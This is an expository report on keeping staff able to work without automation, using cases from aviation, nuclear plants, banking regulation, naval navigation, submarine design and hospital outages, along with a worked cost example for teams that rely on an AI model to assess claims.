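NATS could have learned from a tabletop discussion before August 2023 that nobody at its Prestwick centre had trained to enter a full flight plan. Monzo limits the risk of live testing by keeping only a small number of customers on its backup at any time.

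Drills should follow each case to the end, because a team can have enough people overall but too few in one role. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a machine learning conference where reviewers assess papers and area chairs use the reviews to help decide which to accept. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by about 60% and the number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs rose by only 32%. Submissions per area chair therefore increased from 11.6 to 14.1. Similarly, an insurer could have plenty of people to assess claims during an outage but only two authorized to approve large payments.

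Short drills can miss problems that build up over time. By the second day of an outage, an insurer's customers would be phoning about the backlog, and the staff who answered would have less time to assess claims.

### An audit that found no record of practice

In January 2016, the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported on how the FAA oversees pilots' use of automation. The report, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, covers nine airlines that the auditors chose at random from 81, and the FAA offices that oversee them.

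The auditors found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automated systems 90% of the time, but said no industry-wide analysis supported this number. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Almost three years after the FAA encouraged manual flying in a 2013 alert, it had not determined whether pilots were flying by hand more often.

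None of the airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to practise manual flying, and neither the airlines nor the FAA tracked which exercises pilots flew by hand. One airline emphasised manual flying for first officers, while another encouraged crews to use full automation even in the simulator.

Nine airlines are too few to give precise national figures. If two of the nine had analysed autopilot use, the share among all 81 could plausibly be from about 4% to nearly 60%. The finding about the FAA is more reliable because it concerns the agency's own procedures.

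Airlines can measure manual flying from data their aircraft already record. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from an aviation safety group for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew manually for less than five minutes per flight on average. For flights longer than 50 minutes, that is less than the 10% of flight time implied by the FAA's 90% estimate. The advisory does not name the airlines or explain how the group chose them.

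#### What the FAA did afterwards

The first of the auditors' two recommendations was to develop measures that airlines could use to train and assess pilots in monitoring the aircraft and its automation. The FAA agreed to publish guidance on monitoring by the end of January 2017, but it rejected using such measures as the basis for training.

The second recommendation was to develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough training to maintain their manual skills. The FAA accepted this but pointed to a rule it had issued in 2013, which added compulsory manual manoeuvres but gave airlines until 2019 to introduce them. The auditors objected that the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra manoeuvres would be enough, and they left both recommendations open.

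The FAA then issued the 2017 alert and 2022 circular described earlier. In the circular, the FAA advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights and to review their policies regularly using safety data and training feedback. An airline that follows this advice may well start to measure practice, but the circular is not binding.

After two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Department of Transportation's inspector general also examined how the FAA sets training requirements for pilots of American-certified aircraft. It found that the FAA's guidance on individual aircraft did not clearly state how much experience the agency assumed pilots would have. The published summary gives no figure for manual flying.

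Sunjoo Advani, who runs the company International Development of Technology, surveyed training managers and chief pilots at about two dozen airlines. About 30% admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots flew by hand, according to *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), trade publisher Halldale's account of his conference talk. All the European airlines claimed to know, but Advani questioned some of their answers because those airlines left monitoring to their safety departments, and he thought training departments should do it.

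An airline that monitors only the outcome of a flight can miss poor technique, which is why Ebbatson analysed pilots' control movements. In data from one airline outside Europe, Advani found that 25 to 30% of pilots used the rudder heavily after switching off the autopilot on approach, though their landings did not necessarily count as bad.

### A survey of 5,650 pilots

For *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills* (2020), the International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body for airlines, asked pilots about their practice. It sent 42 questions to more than 8,000 people in the industry, and 5,650 captains and first officers replied.

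IATA's survey drew many replies, but IATA describes no random selection and set no regional targets. Many respondents stopped partway through, and only 3,358 rated their own manual flying. Pilots who finish a long questionnaire on manual flying may care about it more than their colleagues do.

The table shows how many said their airline allowed and supported manual flying without any limits.

| Region where the pilot is based | Pilots who answered | Share answering yes |
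|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1,584 | 57% |
| North America | 222 | 55% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 697 | 38% |
| Africa | 195 | 38% |
| North Asia | 111 | 31% |
| Asia Pacific | 1,020 | 29% |
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 67 | 25% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1,346 | 13% |

The overall share was 36%, or 44% without the pilots based in the Middle East and North Africa. These figures count pilots rather than airlines, so an airline with 500 respondents has 500 times the influence of an airline with one. They cannot show what share of airlines restrict manual flying.

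About 58% of those who answered a later question said their airline encouraged manual flying when the weather, traffic and workload made it safe. About 31% said their airline wanted the autopilot on as soon as possible after takeoff and off as late as possible before landing. IATA points out that this policy can leave a pilot only a few minutes of manual flying on a long flight.

A policy can allow practice but restrict it to conditions that people rarely encounter. One airline in the 2016 audit limited manual flying to "low-threat" environments, but its senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

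### Why pilots leave the autopilot on

In IATA's survey, 82% of respondents said manual flying affected coordination between the two pilots. Many commented that it increased the workload, especially for the pilot who monitors the flight while the other steers.

Pilots said they avoided manual flying mainly in bad weather, poor visibility and busy airspace, and when they were tired. Each is a sensible reason to use the autopilot on a particular flight, but a pilot who always flies into busy airports after a long night may never find a good time to practise.

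Airspace procedures and rules also give pilots fewer opportunities to fly by hand. By the time of the 2016 audit, the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 flight procedures that rely on automation, which can save fuel and fit more aircraft into the same space. Airlines also had to use the autopilot above 29,000 feet, where aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation.

Only 168 of 3,778 pilots told IATA they had recently flown manually in cruise, the phase of flight in which the Air France crew had to take over. The rules for high altitude may partly explain this. Simulators could make up for the lack of practice, but only 18% of those who answered a later question said their manual training covered cruise, compared with 95% for approaches and aborted landings. Almost a third of the pilots who assessed their own skills felt less competent at high speed and high altitude.

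About 60% of respondents also said manual flying took up less than a fifth of their recurrent simulator training, and some commented that compulsory exercises left little time for it.

#### Fear of blame

When IATA asked pilots whether they had ever been reluctant to switch off the autopilot, 37% said yes. Their reasons included fatigue, bad weather, lack of confidence and fear of punishment. Airlines use recorded flight data to detect when a flight goes outside set limits, such as by approaching too fast, so a pilot who flies by hand risks an alert that the autopilot might have avoided.

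Some respondents described warning letters and dismissals over such alerts. One wrote that company manuals seemed to encourage manual flying, "but the safety culture discourages it". IATA published only a selection of these comments, so they don't show how often airlines punish pilots. But the managers and chief pilots in Advani's survey also reported that pilots avoided manual flying for fear of triggering alerts.

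The lack of records is harder to fix because pilots may practise manual flying even less if airlines start to record it and they fear managers will use the results against them. IATA recommends that airlines monitor manual flying without punishing pilots for the results. RASG-PA suggests that airlines tolerate more variation from crews who are practising, until their flying improves.

An airline can tolerate only so much more deviation when passengers are on board. It could keep its limits for dangerous deviations and respond to smaller ones during declared practice by offering training. It could also record how often pilots practise and how well they fly as separate measures, so that a pilot gets credit for practising even when the approach is untidy.

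An office would face the same problem. A claims assessor who works without the model for a morning will probably finish fewer cases and make more mistakes than colleagues who use it. If her manager judges everyone by the same weekly figures, she will have good reason to avoid practicing without the model.

### What pilots think of their own skill

About 68% of pilots who answered IATA's question on their manual flying skill rated it good or very good, and fewer than 4% rated it weak or insufficient. IATA notes that airline instructors' grades were less favourable. The OIG points to a similar gap in Gillen's study. Although 80% of those pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the standard of 4.

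IATA's survey shows that many pilots are concerned about a decline in manual flying skills. It does not confirm that a significant number have become worse at manual flying, as IATA says it does, because IATA asked pilots for their opinions and did not test them.

Pilots' survey answers about how often they practice flying by hand are hard to interpret. When asked what share of their approaches they flew with the autopilot off, 614 pilots answered 0% and 526 answered 100%. Pilots usually land by hand, so some probably counted the last minute before landing as part of the approach and others did not. Recorded flight data would avoid this ambiguity.

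The survey is more useful for showing where pilots feel least prepared. About 45% felt less competent at handling failures that affect the flight controls, compared with 9% for basic control of pitch and thrust. An airline could use these answers to choose what to test first.

### Tests that people can pass with the automation on

Airlines test pilots regularly, but the 2016 audit found that the tests often let them use automation. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of a mistake. A pilot could therefore pass without showing how well they would fly after the autopilot failed.

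The tests were also weak on monitoring, the skill pilots need to notice a failure. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned it. FAA inspectors told the auditors that the only way they knew to assess it was to listen to what pilots called out during a flight. An inspector could instead change an autopilot setting in the simulator without warning and time how long the crew took to notice.

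Pilots may also perform better in a drill they can predict than they would in a real failure. The auditors cite a 2013 NASA study that gave pilots abnormal events both as the predictable exercises common in airline training and under less predictable conditions. The researchers concluded that responses learned in training may not carry over well to real flights. In IATA's survey, 92% of respondents wanted more training in unexpected changes from automatic to manual flying, and 75% wanted more training in expected ones.

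A surprise drill carries risks if the work is real. To limit these risks, an organisation could tell staff that a drill will happen sometime in March without revealing the day or the fault. Staff would know what to do if they suspected a real emergency, but they could not reread the manual the night before the drill.

### Switching off an AI model on purpose

Banks' continuity plans for AI often list manual reviews, backup queues and rules for passing on urgent cases. In *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, Galletti and Goldman ask whether banks could run these at full scale with their current staff and skills, given that they have cut back the older procedures. They want boards to consider whether realistic exercises support their confidence. Their opinion article names no bank that has run such an exercise and gives no test results.

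Galletti and Goldman also point out that a bank's own staff may suspend a model that is still running because they doubt its output. A drill that begins by announcing that the model is down skips this decision. Trainers could instead give staff a few suspicious results and see who reports them, who has the authority to stop the model, and how long that person takes to decide.

An office can reduce the risk of a live drill by hiding the model's output from one team while the model keeps running. The team decides real cases without help. Before the decisions take effect, a supervisor compares them with the model's and sends any disagreements to an expert, since either the team or the model could be wrong. The expert should also check a sample of cases on which they agree, in case both made the same mistake.

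This arrangement tests skill and speed while the model and its connections still work, so it would not reveal, for example, that staff sign in through the AI provider or that the case notes exist only in the model's interface. To find such problems, the office would sometimes have to cut the connection, preferably at a quiet time and with an engineer ready to restore it.

Drills also have to reach everyone. A company that tests one of its 12 teams each quarter will drill each team only once every three years. If a fifth of its staff are replaced each year, about half of a team will be new by its next drill. The company should therefore record when each person, rather than each team, last worked without the model.

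## What keeping people ready costs

Keeping staff in practice costs money every year, while the failure they are practising for may not happen for a decade. The cost has five parts.

- Training time. Staff spend hours in a classroom, simulator or test when they could be working.
- Simulators and tools. Somebody has to build them and keep them matched to the real system.
- Lost output. A person working unaided usually finishes fewer cases than a person working with a good model.
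- Spare staff. A team that must cover an outage, or cover for colleagues in training, needs more people than its normal workload requires.
- Added risk. Someone who practises on a real flight or a real claim may make a mistake that the automation would have avoided.

### Half an hour more in the simulator

Regulators have to estimate costs when they propose new training. The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) made exercises such as stall recovery compulsory for airline pilots. To time the exercises, the agency had two of its pilots fly them in an Airbus A330 simulator. It estimated that they would add 90 to 135 minutes to a new pilot's training and 30 to 45 minutes to each round of recurrent training. It priced the simulator at $500 an hour, with the instructor as an additional cost, so the added time in each round of recurrent training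 costs $250 to $375 in simulator rental, excluding pay.

The FAA estimated that the rule would cost the industry $274.1 million to $353.7 million and bring $689.2 million in benefits, according to World Airline News. These figures cover 2019 to 2028, in 2012 dollars. The agency also estimated the cost at higher simulator prices: $323.1 million at $550 an hour and $332.4 million at $600. The $9.3 million difference implies about 186,000 simulator hours over the ten years. At $500 an hour, those hours would cost $93 million, or about 30% of the midpoint of the FAA's range. Most of the money therefore goes to other things, such as pilots' and instructors' time, ground lessons and paperwork.

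Airlines had objected to an earlier draft because they book simulators in four-hour blocks. If a 30-minute exercise requires an extra block, the airline pays for eight times the simulator time it uses. The FAA replied that airlines had five years to change their bookings and contracts. It left travel out of its cost estimate because it expected the exercises to fit into existing training days, but calculated that the benefits would exceed the costs even with an extra day of travel.

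Many simulators could not realistically reproduce a full stall, so the FAA set new technical standards for them in a second rule in 2016, according to its *Air Carrier Training*. The agency had assumed that the $500 hourly rate would cover the upgrades.

### One week in six at a nuclear plant

Reactor operators' training takes far more time than these additions to pilots' schedules. At one American company, new operators train for 18 months before the NRC tests them. They then spend a week in the classroom and simulator for every five weeks of work, or about 17% of their time, according to Southern Nuclear's *National Safety Month*. To keep 25 operators at work, a plant on this schedule must employ 30, before allowing for holidays and illness. But the training covers the whole job, so only part of it prepares crews to take over from failed automation.

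Checking operators' training takes much less time than the training itself. An operator who works 48 forty-hour weeks a year spends about 320 hours in training, and the NRC budgets roughly a quarter of that time each year for inspecting all the operators at a typical site.

A simulator that replicates a control room is expensive to maintain because many of its parts are obsolete. NS Energy reports that one paper recorder can cost up to €40,000. EDF, which runs France's reactors, has installed simulators at five plants that display the controls on touch screens. It expects updating them to match changes in the control room to take half as long. EDF and its supplier, Corys, also expect the new simulators to be cheaper, but they have an interest in the project's success and give no price for a complete simulator.

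EDF's British company chose physical panels for the second reactor's simulator at its Dungeness B plant, the most expensive of three options, because it judged them the most realistic and effective for training. According to Nuclear Engineering International, simulator upgrades typically take 24 to 30 months, and projects with several phases take five or six years.

American plants usually want the simulator upgraded about six months before the real control room, so that crews can practise first. At Tricastin in France, however, EDF updated the shared simulator only after modifying half of the site's reactors, so training matched only some of them. An office simulator would be much cheaper to alter, but the office would have to budget for updating it whenever the provider changed the model.

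### What financial firms pay for tests

The European Commission estimated the cost of DORA before proposing it in 2020. One requirement was an advanced security test, in which specialists imitate attackers, costing about €250,000 to €500,000 each time. The Commission assumed that about 1% of the EU's 21,233 financial firms were important enough to need one, and that half of these already had a testing programme. That left about 100 firms, at a total cost of €25 million to €50 million.

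Other firms would save money because countries would recognise each other's tests. The Commission estimated savings of €11 million to €88 million for 44 banking groups that work across borders, which could outweigh the cost of the new tests.

The Commission's estimate of DORA's wider benefits is much less certain. It assumed that DORA would prevent a tenth of the EU financial sector's losses from cyber incidents. It put those losses at $2 billion to $27 billion a year, so the benefit could be anywhere from $200 million to $2.7 billion a year. The Commission could not estimate firms' one-off spending on better systems because their existing systems varied so much.

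These figures cover the cost of testing a bank's computers, but not of keeping enough staff who can screen payments or assess loans by hand.

### Spare staff and practice on real work

NATS considered using extra staff to enter flight plans by hand, each of whom would have cost almost £54,000 a year. Staff like these would have little to do on most days unless the organisation gave them other work that they could drop in an emergency.

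Rest rules for pilots can add a similar cost, because an airline that gives its crews more rest may need more pilots to fly the same schedule. The FAA excluded cargo airlines from its 2011 rest rule. A later analysis put the cost of including them at $550 million and the benefit at no more than $31 million, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Rejects Call to Expand Rest Rule to Cargo Operators* (2012). The published totals do not show how much of the cost was for extra crew. Several pilots' organisations called the exemption a mistake, and the president of the UPS pilots' union objected to using a cost-benefit analysis.

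Practice on real work needs no simulator and still produces some output, but customers share the risk. The FAA avoids this risk for stalls by requiring pilots to practise them in a full flight simulator. Simulated practice can also save money. AIN (2018) reports that the FAA expected a set of rule changes, including wider use of training devices, to save pilots and operators up to $113.5 million over five years. Practising in an aircraft uses fuel and adds to maintenance. An office has no such expense, so it has a weaker financial reason to move practice away from real cases.

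### A worked example for an AI-assisted team

Suppose a team does most of its cases with a model and a share *p* without it. If an unaided case takes *k* times as long as an assisted one, the team's workload, compared with doing every case with the model, is

(1 − *p*) + *p* × *k*

If staff do 5% of cases unaided, at one-third of their assisted speed, the same caseload takes 0.95 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.10 times as long. A team of 20 would need 22 people to finish in the same time.

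The table shows how much extra staff time other combinations would require.

| Share of cases done unaided | Unaided case takes twice as long | Three times | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 90% |

Practice therefore adds more time as the model makes people faster. But the model also saves more time, and practice never uses up a larger share of that saving than the share of cases the team does unaided. In the 5% example, if doing every case with the model takes 1 unit of time, doing every case by hand takes 3, so the model saves 2 units. Practice uses up 0.10 of those units, or 5%. The percentage would be the same if unaided cases took ten times as long as cases done with the model.

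Staff could instead practise on old cases, where mistakes would not affect customers. This would take more time, because they would still have to process every new case. Practice equal to 5% of the caseload would add 15% to the team's work, compared with 10% for practice on current cases. Practice on current cases also gives the firm a regular sample of independent decisions, which could help it notice if the model's quality fell without any obvious sign.

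Testing adds a little more. If each person works 220 days a year and takes a half-day test every quarter, and experts spend 40 days a year preparing and marking the tests, the team needs about 22.4 people, 12% more than the original 20. At £50,000 a person, the extra staff cost £120,000 a year.

The firm also has to include the cost of extra mistakes. If the team handles 100,000 cases a year, staff do 5,000 of them unaided. Three more mistakes per 100 of these cases would mean 150 more a year, costing £30,000 at £200 each. This would bring the total cost of readiness to £150,000 a year, compared with £1 million for the original team.

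All of these inputs are invented, and a firm would need to measure its own:

- how long staff take with and without the model on a random mix of cases, since they may otherwise choose easy ones to do by hand
- how many mistakes they make each way, and what a mistake costs
- how much time testing takes
- how much unaided work people need in order to keep passing the test

The last is the hardest to find out. The research on skill decay doesn't show that 5% is enough, and the right share probably differs between tasks. Evidence on generative AI is especially scarce. Studies of outages and bans measure how much output falls when people lose a model, but not the cost of keeping them ready to work without it. A firm can't safely estimate its staff's current unaided speed from how fast they worked before the model arrived, because experienced people may have slowed down and newer colleagues may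 never have done the work without it. If unaided work becomes slower as skills fade, a firm that puts off practice will pay more for each practice case later.

### Comparing the cost with a failure

The team in the example spends £1.5 million on readiness over ten years. If it expects one serious failure in that time, that spending pays for itself only if practised staff would reduce the damage by more than £1.5 million. Counting the whole loss from the failure would overstate the benefit, because even a well-prepared team would not prevent all of it.

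The 2013 FAA rule followed an accident in which a takeover failed. In February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 was approaching Buffalo, New York, when a device called a stick shaker vibrated the controls to warn of a stall. The captain pulled the control column back when he should have pushed it forward. The crash killed all 49 people aboard and one person on the ground. The FAA believes the new training would probably have prevented the accident or made it less serious.

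In a separate evaluation of a proposed rule for pilots, the FAA valued each death avoided at $6.0 million or $8.4 million. At those values, the 50 deaths near Buffalo represent a loss of $300 million to $420 million, roughly what the training rule was expected to cost the industry over ten years.

To estimate how much the training would save in a typical decade, the FAA looked at 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009, or about five every ten years, and scored how effective the training would have been in each. The estimated benefit of $689.2 million works out at roughly $138 million for each of those five accidents, far below the loss at Buffalo. Airlines objected that accidents had become rarer since 1988, but the estimated benefit rose by about 17% when the FAA used only ten years of data.

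The results of such calculations can depend on a single rare event. In the evaluation that valued deaths at $6.0 million and $8.4 million, the proposed rule's expected cost of $803.5 million exceeded its expected benefit of $464 million to $589 million. Yet the FAA noted that preventing one crash of an ordinary 150-seat airliner in the near future would be worth more than the rule's entire cost.

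Losses from office systems vary just as widely. The European Commission's DORA assessment lists a £330 million loss at the British bank TSB after a computer failure, equal to 17.6% of the bank's capital, and a $10 million loss at Banco de Chile, equal to 0.2%. Neither figure measures how much money staff with more practice would have saved.

### Who pays and who benefits

An organisation usually pays for practice, but its customers and the public bear part of the harm when it is unprepared. Suppose the team's practice costs £150,000 a year and would prevent £2.5 million of harm in a failure that happens once every ten years. It prevents an average of £250,000 of harm a year, so it is worthwhile for society. But if customers bear 60% of the harm, the organisation saves only £100,000 a year and has a financial reason to skip the practice.

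Compensation rules can reduce this gap by making the firm pay for more of the harm. A regulator can also require a minimum amount of practice or level of performance. In Gan and Gan's model, a moderate minimum raised the cost of the strongest checker by only about 15%.

Staff benefit too, because they keep a skill that other employers value. But they can take that skill to a competitor that has not paid for their training, and in Singh and colleagues' model this can discourage firms from training them. Sharing equipment lowers the cost for each team. At some French sites, six teams of operators train on one simulator. Small firms in the same trade could also share practice cases if they removed confidential details.

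Competition makes it harder for firms to keep up voluntary practice. A firm that pays for practice has higher costs than a rival that does not, and customers may see no difference between the two until both lose their model. Requiring all firms to do a minimum amount of practice removes that disadvantage, but the requirement would waste money if it also covered work that could safely wait for the model to return.

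## Whether skills can be rebuilt once practised staff are gone

An organisation that skips practice saves money every year and may plan to retrain people if the need arises. How long retraining would take depends mainly on who is left to teach.

### Who still knows the work

Suppose an insurer has relied for several years on an AI model to assess claims and now has to assess them by hand. It could be in one of three positions.

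- Its experts are out of practice. The people who assessed claims before the model arrived still work there, but they are slow and have forgotten some of the rules.
- It has a few experts and many novices. Most of the experienced assessors have retired or changed jobs, and their replacements have only ever reviewed the model's results.
- Nobody has done the work unaided. The insurer has manuals and old files, but no one who can say whether a decision based on them is sound.

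Refresher training reminds people of what they once knew, so it helps only experts who are out of practice. Even they may need more than a short course, as the accountants who lost their asset software did.

When only a few experts remain, their teaching time limits how quickly others can be trained. Suppose the insurer needs 60 people who can assess claims by hand and has four. Each can supervise three trainees at a time, and training takes six months. If only the original four can teach, they train 12 new assessors every six months, and reaching 60 takes two and a half years. If each new assessor can start teaching at once, the insurer has 16 after six months and 64 after a year. But newly qualified assessors may teach badly, and experts who are teaching have less time for urgent claims.

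If nobody has done the work unaided, trainees can practise but nobody can reliably correct them. Past decisions are a doubtful guide because the model made many of them. *AI Debris* warns that a system's outputs often enter an organisation's records as if they were accurate, and stay there after the system has gone. Trainees who copy those decisions may learn the model's mistakes. *AI as Teammate* uses the term mis-skilling for learning a flawed skill that looks like a real one. It cites an experiment in which medical students diagnosed less accurately with misleading AI explanations than with no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched how often they were right. Gan and Gan's reserve calculation would not help this insurer because it assumes a known delay before training takes effect, and nobody could say how long that delay would be.

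### Navigating by the stars again

The US Navy gave up celestial navigation, a manual skill, and later tried to restore it. The navigator uses a sextant to measure the angles of stars and other bodies above the horizon, then calculates the ship's position from them. The US Naval Academy taught this for more than a century.

By 1995 GPS could locate a ship to within feet, while a skilled celestial navigator might manage 1.5 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015). A review panel judged the Naval Academy's compulsory course in celestial navigation outdated. Its superintendent consulted ship commanders, cut the course and added lessons on computer navigation. The newspaper dates this to 1998, but Arneson (2015), in the Navy's account, *Charting a New Course*, says the academy removed the subject in 2006. The Navy also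 ended the training across its fleet that year.

The Navy resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011, and the academy began teaching the subject again in 2015. The main reason was concern about cyberattacks on electronic navigation. Ryan Rogers, deputy chairman of the academy's navigation department, told the Los Angeles Times that the problem with relying on computers was that "there's no backup". Arneson adds that cyberattacks are not the most likely reason for a ship to lose GPS, and that electrical faults, worn equipment and satellite malfunctions could also cause it.

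The Navy could draw on existing knowledge and equipment to rebuild its teaching of celestial navigation. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, and one of its instructors shared his materials. The Naval Academy still had its sextants and could use a standard textbook. Expertise had become scarcer elsewhere. The Coast Guard Academy had dropped its dedicated course about ten years earlier, though its cadets still used a sextant on a sailing ship. A foundation that once had more than 500 celestial navigators disbanded in 2002, and its founder said the old navigators had all died.

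The academy restored only three hours of teaching on celestial navigation, as part of an existing navigation course, with slides, homework and tests. Michigan Public (2016) describes a class of 20 midshipmen, or trainee officers, in which two hesitantly raised their hands when the teacher asked who had ever found their position from the stars. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* reports that midshipmen who take the classes probably won't be able to plot a course by the stars right away. One person it quotes thought that learning to use a sextant at sea could fill a whole year of classes.

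Nearly 600 midshipmen encounter celestial navigation on summer training cruises, and the Navy formally requires new officers to learn it so that the teaching will last. But these measures mostly restore familiarity with the theory, and a ship that lost GPS would still need someone who had taken many sightings.

An office would find it hard to do what the Navy did. The Navy could take years to restore the training because GPS kept working throughout. Celestial navigation also stayed valid while the academy wasn't teaching it, because the stars and the geometry hadn't changed. If an insurer had stopped assessing claims by hand in 1998, its old manuals would have been badly out of date by 2015, because the law and its own policies would have changed.

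### Britain's Astute submarines

Britain's attempt to design a new class of nuclear submarine shows how costly it can be to rebuild skills for complex work. The designers had lost practice or left because there was too little submarine work, not because automation had replaced them. RAND, a research organisation, examined the programme for the Ministry of Defence in *Learning from Experience* (2011).

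When the Astute contract began in March 1997, almost 20 years had passed since the design of the previous class, Vanguard. Employment at the Barrow shipyard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000, and many approved suppliers had left the industry. The yard had kept some designers busy on surface ships, but that work was much simpler, and it continued to take up time they could have spent on Astute after the project started.

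Some people with submarine experience were still available, but the programme used them poorly. The main contractor, GEC Marconi, had never designed a submarine. It put its design team in Farnborough, near London, and did not bring in the Barrow designers who had worked on Vanguard. Staff at the Plymouth dockyard maintained Britain's nuclear submarines, but the contractor did not involve them in testing the new one. The ministry had cut its staff at the Barrow yard from 50 to four, so it was slow to notice problems.

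By August 2002 the programme was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. The ministry turned to Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. From 2003 about 100 of its designers and managers helped, roughly a dozen in Barrow and the rest from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, began producing detailed drawings and taught the yard's staff to fit out large sections before joining them together. An Electric Boat employee eventually ran the project at the yard.

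National Audit Office figures from 2009, cited by RAND, put the first Astute submarine 57 months late and the contract £1.35 billion, or 53%, over its original price. Lost skill explains only part of this. GEC Marconi had agreed to an unrealistically low price, and both sides wrongly assumed that new design software would save labour. The contract also paid the yard by the amount of pipe and cable installed, so workers installed them before the design was ready and later had to rip some out. The National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2011* (2011) found that central planning decisions, including one to delay Astute, were the largest cause of that year's cost growth across Britain's 15 biggest defence projects.

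RAND criticised the ministry for failing to foresee the effect of the gap or budget for rebuilding the lost skills. It did not conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap at any price.

#### Keeping a small core

An earlier study, RAND's *Sustaining Design and Production Resources*, proposed keeping a core of about 200 specialists working on submarines between projects. A new class of missile submarine would need about 750 designers and engineers at the peak of the work, so the core would be just over a quarter of the full team. It would include only a few people in some specialities but perhaps two dozen in marine engineering. When a new project began, the core would guide new recruits and people from other shipbuilding work.

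The people who lead a submarine design take 10 to 15 years to develop, so a government cannot hire them quickly in an emergency. But a core of designers kept on between projects needs work to do. RAND suggested that they improve the existing class or design submarines that Britain might never build, though it doubted that such work could fully replace a real project.

*Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007) compared the cost of keeping US submarine designers through a gap in design work with the cost of letting them go and rebuilding the workforce, and found that keeping them was cheaper. In the main scenario, Electric Boat's costs would be lowest if it kept about 800 or more designers and engineers, including those it needed for other submarine work. Starting the next design five years early and spreading the work over 20 years instead of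 15 might be cheaper still.

These estimates assumed that the Navy would begin a new design in 2014. An insurer doesn't know when its next long model failure will come, so it can't be as confident that keeping experts will save money. It could still keep a core of experts by having a few assessors handle real claims without the model all year, instead of giving everyone an occasional morning of practice. These assessors could not clear a full day's claims in an outage, but they could decide the hardest ones and teach the rest of the staff.

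Britain has since tried to avoid another break. According to DefenceTalk's *Royal Navy faces shortage of attack submarines*, the government slowed the Astute programme to prevent a "production gap" before the next class, and the delays added £200 million to the programme's cost. The UK government's *A National Endeavour* promises £6 billion to transform the industrial base and keep submarine production continuous, with a new boat every 18 months.

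### Hospitals that went back to paper

Hospitals hit by cyberattacks have had to rebuild a skill within hours. After an attack in October 2020, the University of Vermont Medical Center shut down all its network systems, including its electronic records. The hospital had practised working without computers, but only for up to 12 hours, according to Report on Patient Privacy (2022). Douglas Gentile, one of the hospital's leaders, said that many residents (doctors in specialist training) and young physicians "had never written paper orders". Members of the IT team had to help them.

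UVM Medical Center also had experienced staff when it suffered a cyberattack, but some were out of practice. Gentile (2022), in *UVM Medical Center Cyber Attack*, a presentation to state legislators, called staff "rusty" on the procedures for a computer failure. The backup computers held only three days of data. Vascular Specialist's *System outage alert* reports that doctors got a read-only copy of the full records two weeks into the attack.

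Nurses at another hospital, where key systems were down for about a month, organised a crash course in paper charting by the end of the first shift. National Nurses United's *Hard Reboot* reports that veterans who remembered paper charting taught newer colleagues who had never done it. This worked quickly because the newer nurses already knew how to assess a patient and only had to learn where to write the results. If an AI model had been making the assessments, a lesson in charting would not have been enough to replace the model.

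Teaching also took time from senior staff. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes Zhao and colleagues' survey of surgical residents at a trauma centre after a ransomware attack. Residents who were competent with digital systems found manual processes difficult, so senior surgeons had to put extra effort into teaching them during the crisis.

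To fall back on paper, a hospital has to keep the forms, the ways of sending orders between departments and the checks, as well as people who remember how to use them. Lisa Watson, an intensive care nurse in Kansas, had used paper charts for about half her career. She told KFF Health News that working on paper after a cyberattack on the Ascension hospital group was "by no means the same", because the hospital no longer had its old system for sending written orders to other departments. She nearly gave a critically ill patient the wrong medicine because she could not scan it as usual.

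These are staff accounts rather than measurements, so they cannot show how many more errors working on paper caused. But they show that a fallback can work when a few people can teach their colleagues a simple procedure. A firm that suddenly loses a learned model might have no one who can do this, no usable records and only hours to prepare. It also could not count on borrowing experts from a competitor, as Britain did from Electric Boat, if the competitor had lost the same model.

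### Where future experts will come from

Today's novices would have to teach the next generation, so a fall in junior hiring could leave organisations short of experts years later. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. As the title suggests, this is a gap among young workers and not a general loss of jobs.

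Other causes could produce a similar gap. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back, and higher interest rates made many firms slower to expand. Both would affect young people most, because a firm that stops hiring usually keeps its existing staff. Some employers may also be hiring fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work later, whether or not it can do it now. Comparing jobs within the same firm would help rule out causes that affect the whole firm, such as interest rates, but not earlier over-hiring of programmers in particular.

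Whatever the cause, the loss of expertise would take time to appear. If a senior claims assessor took as long to develop as a submarine design leader, a firm that hired too few trainees in 2026 would notice the shortage between 2036 and 2041. That shortage could be smaller than the 19% figure suggests if some people enter the occupation later, or larger if the juniors whom firms do hire spend their time approving a model's output.

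Junior staff used to learn by handling cases. When a model handles the cases instead, the employer has to provide the training separately. One way is to use simulated work, as Deloitte does in its audit training. In a few weeks, trainees can work through a range of problems that might take years to come up in ordinary work, and their mistakes harm nobody.

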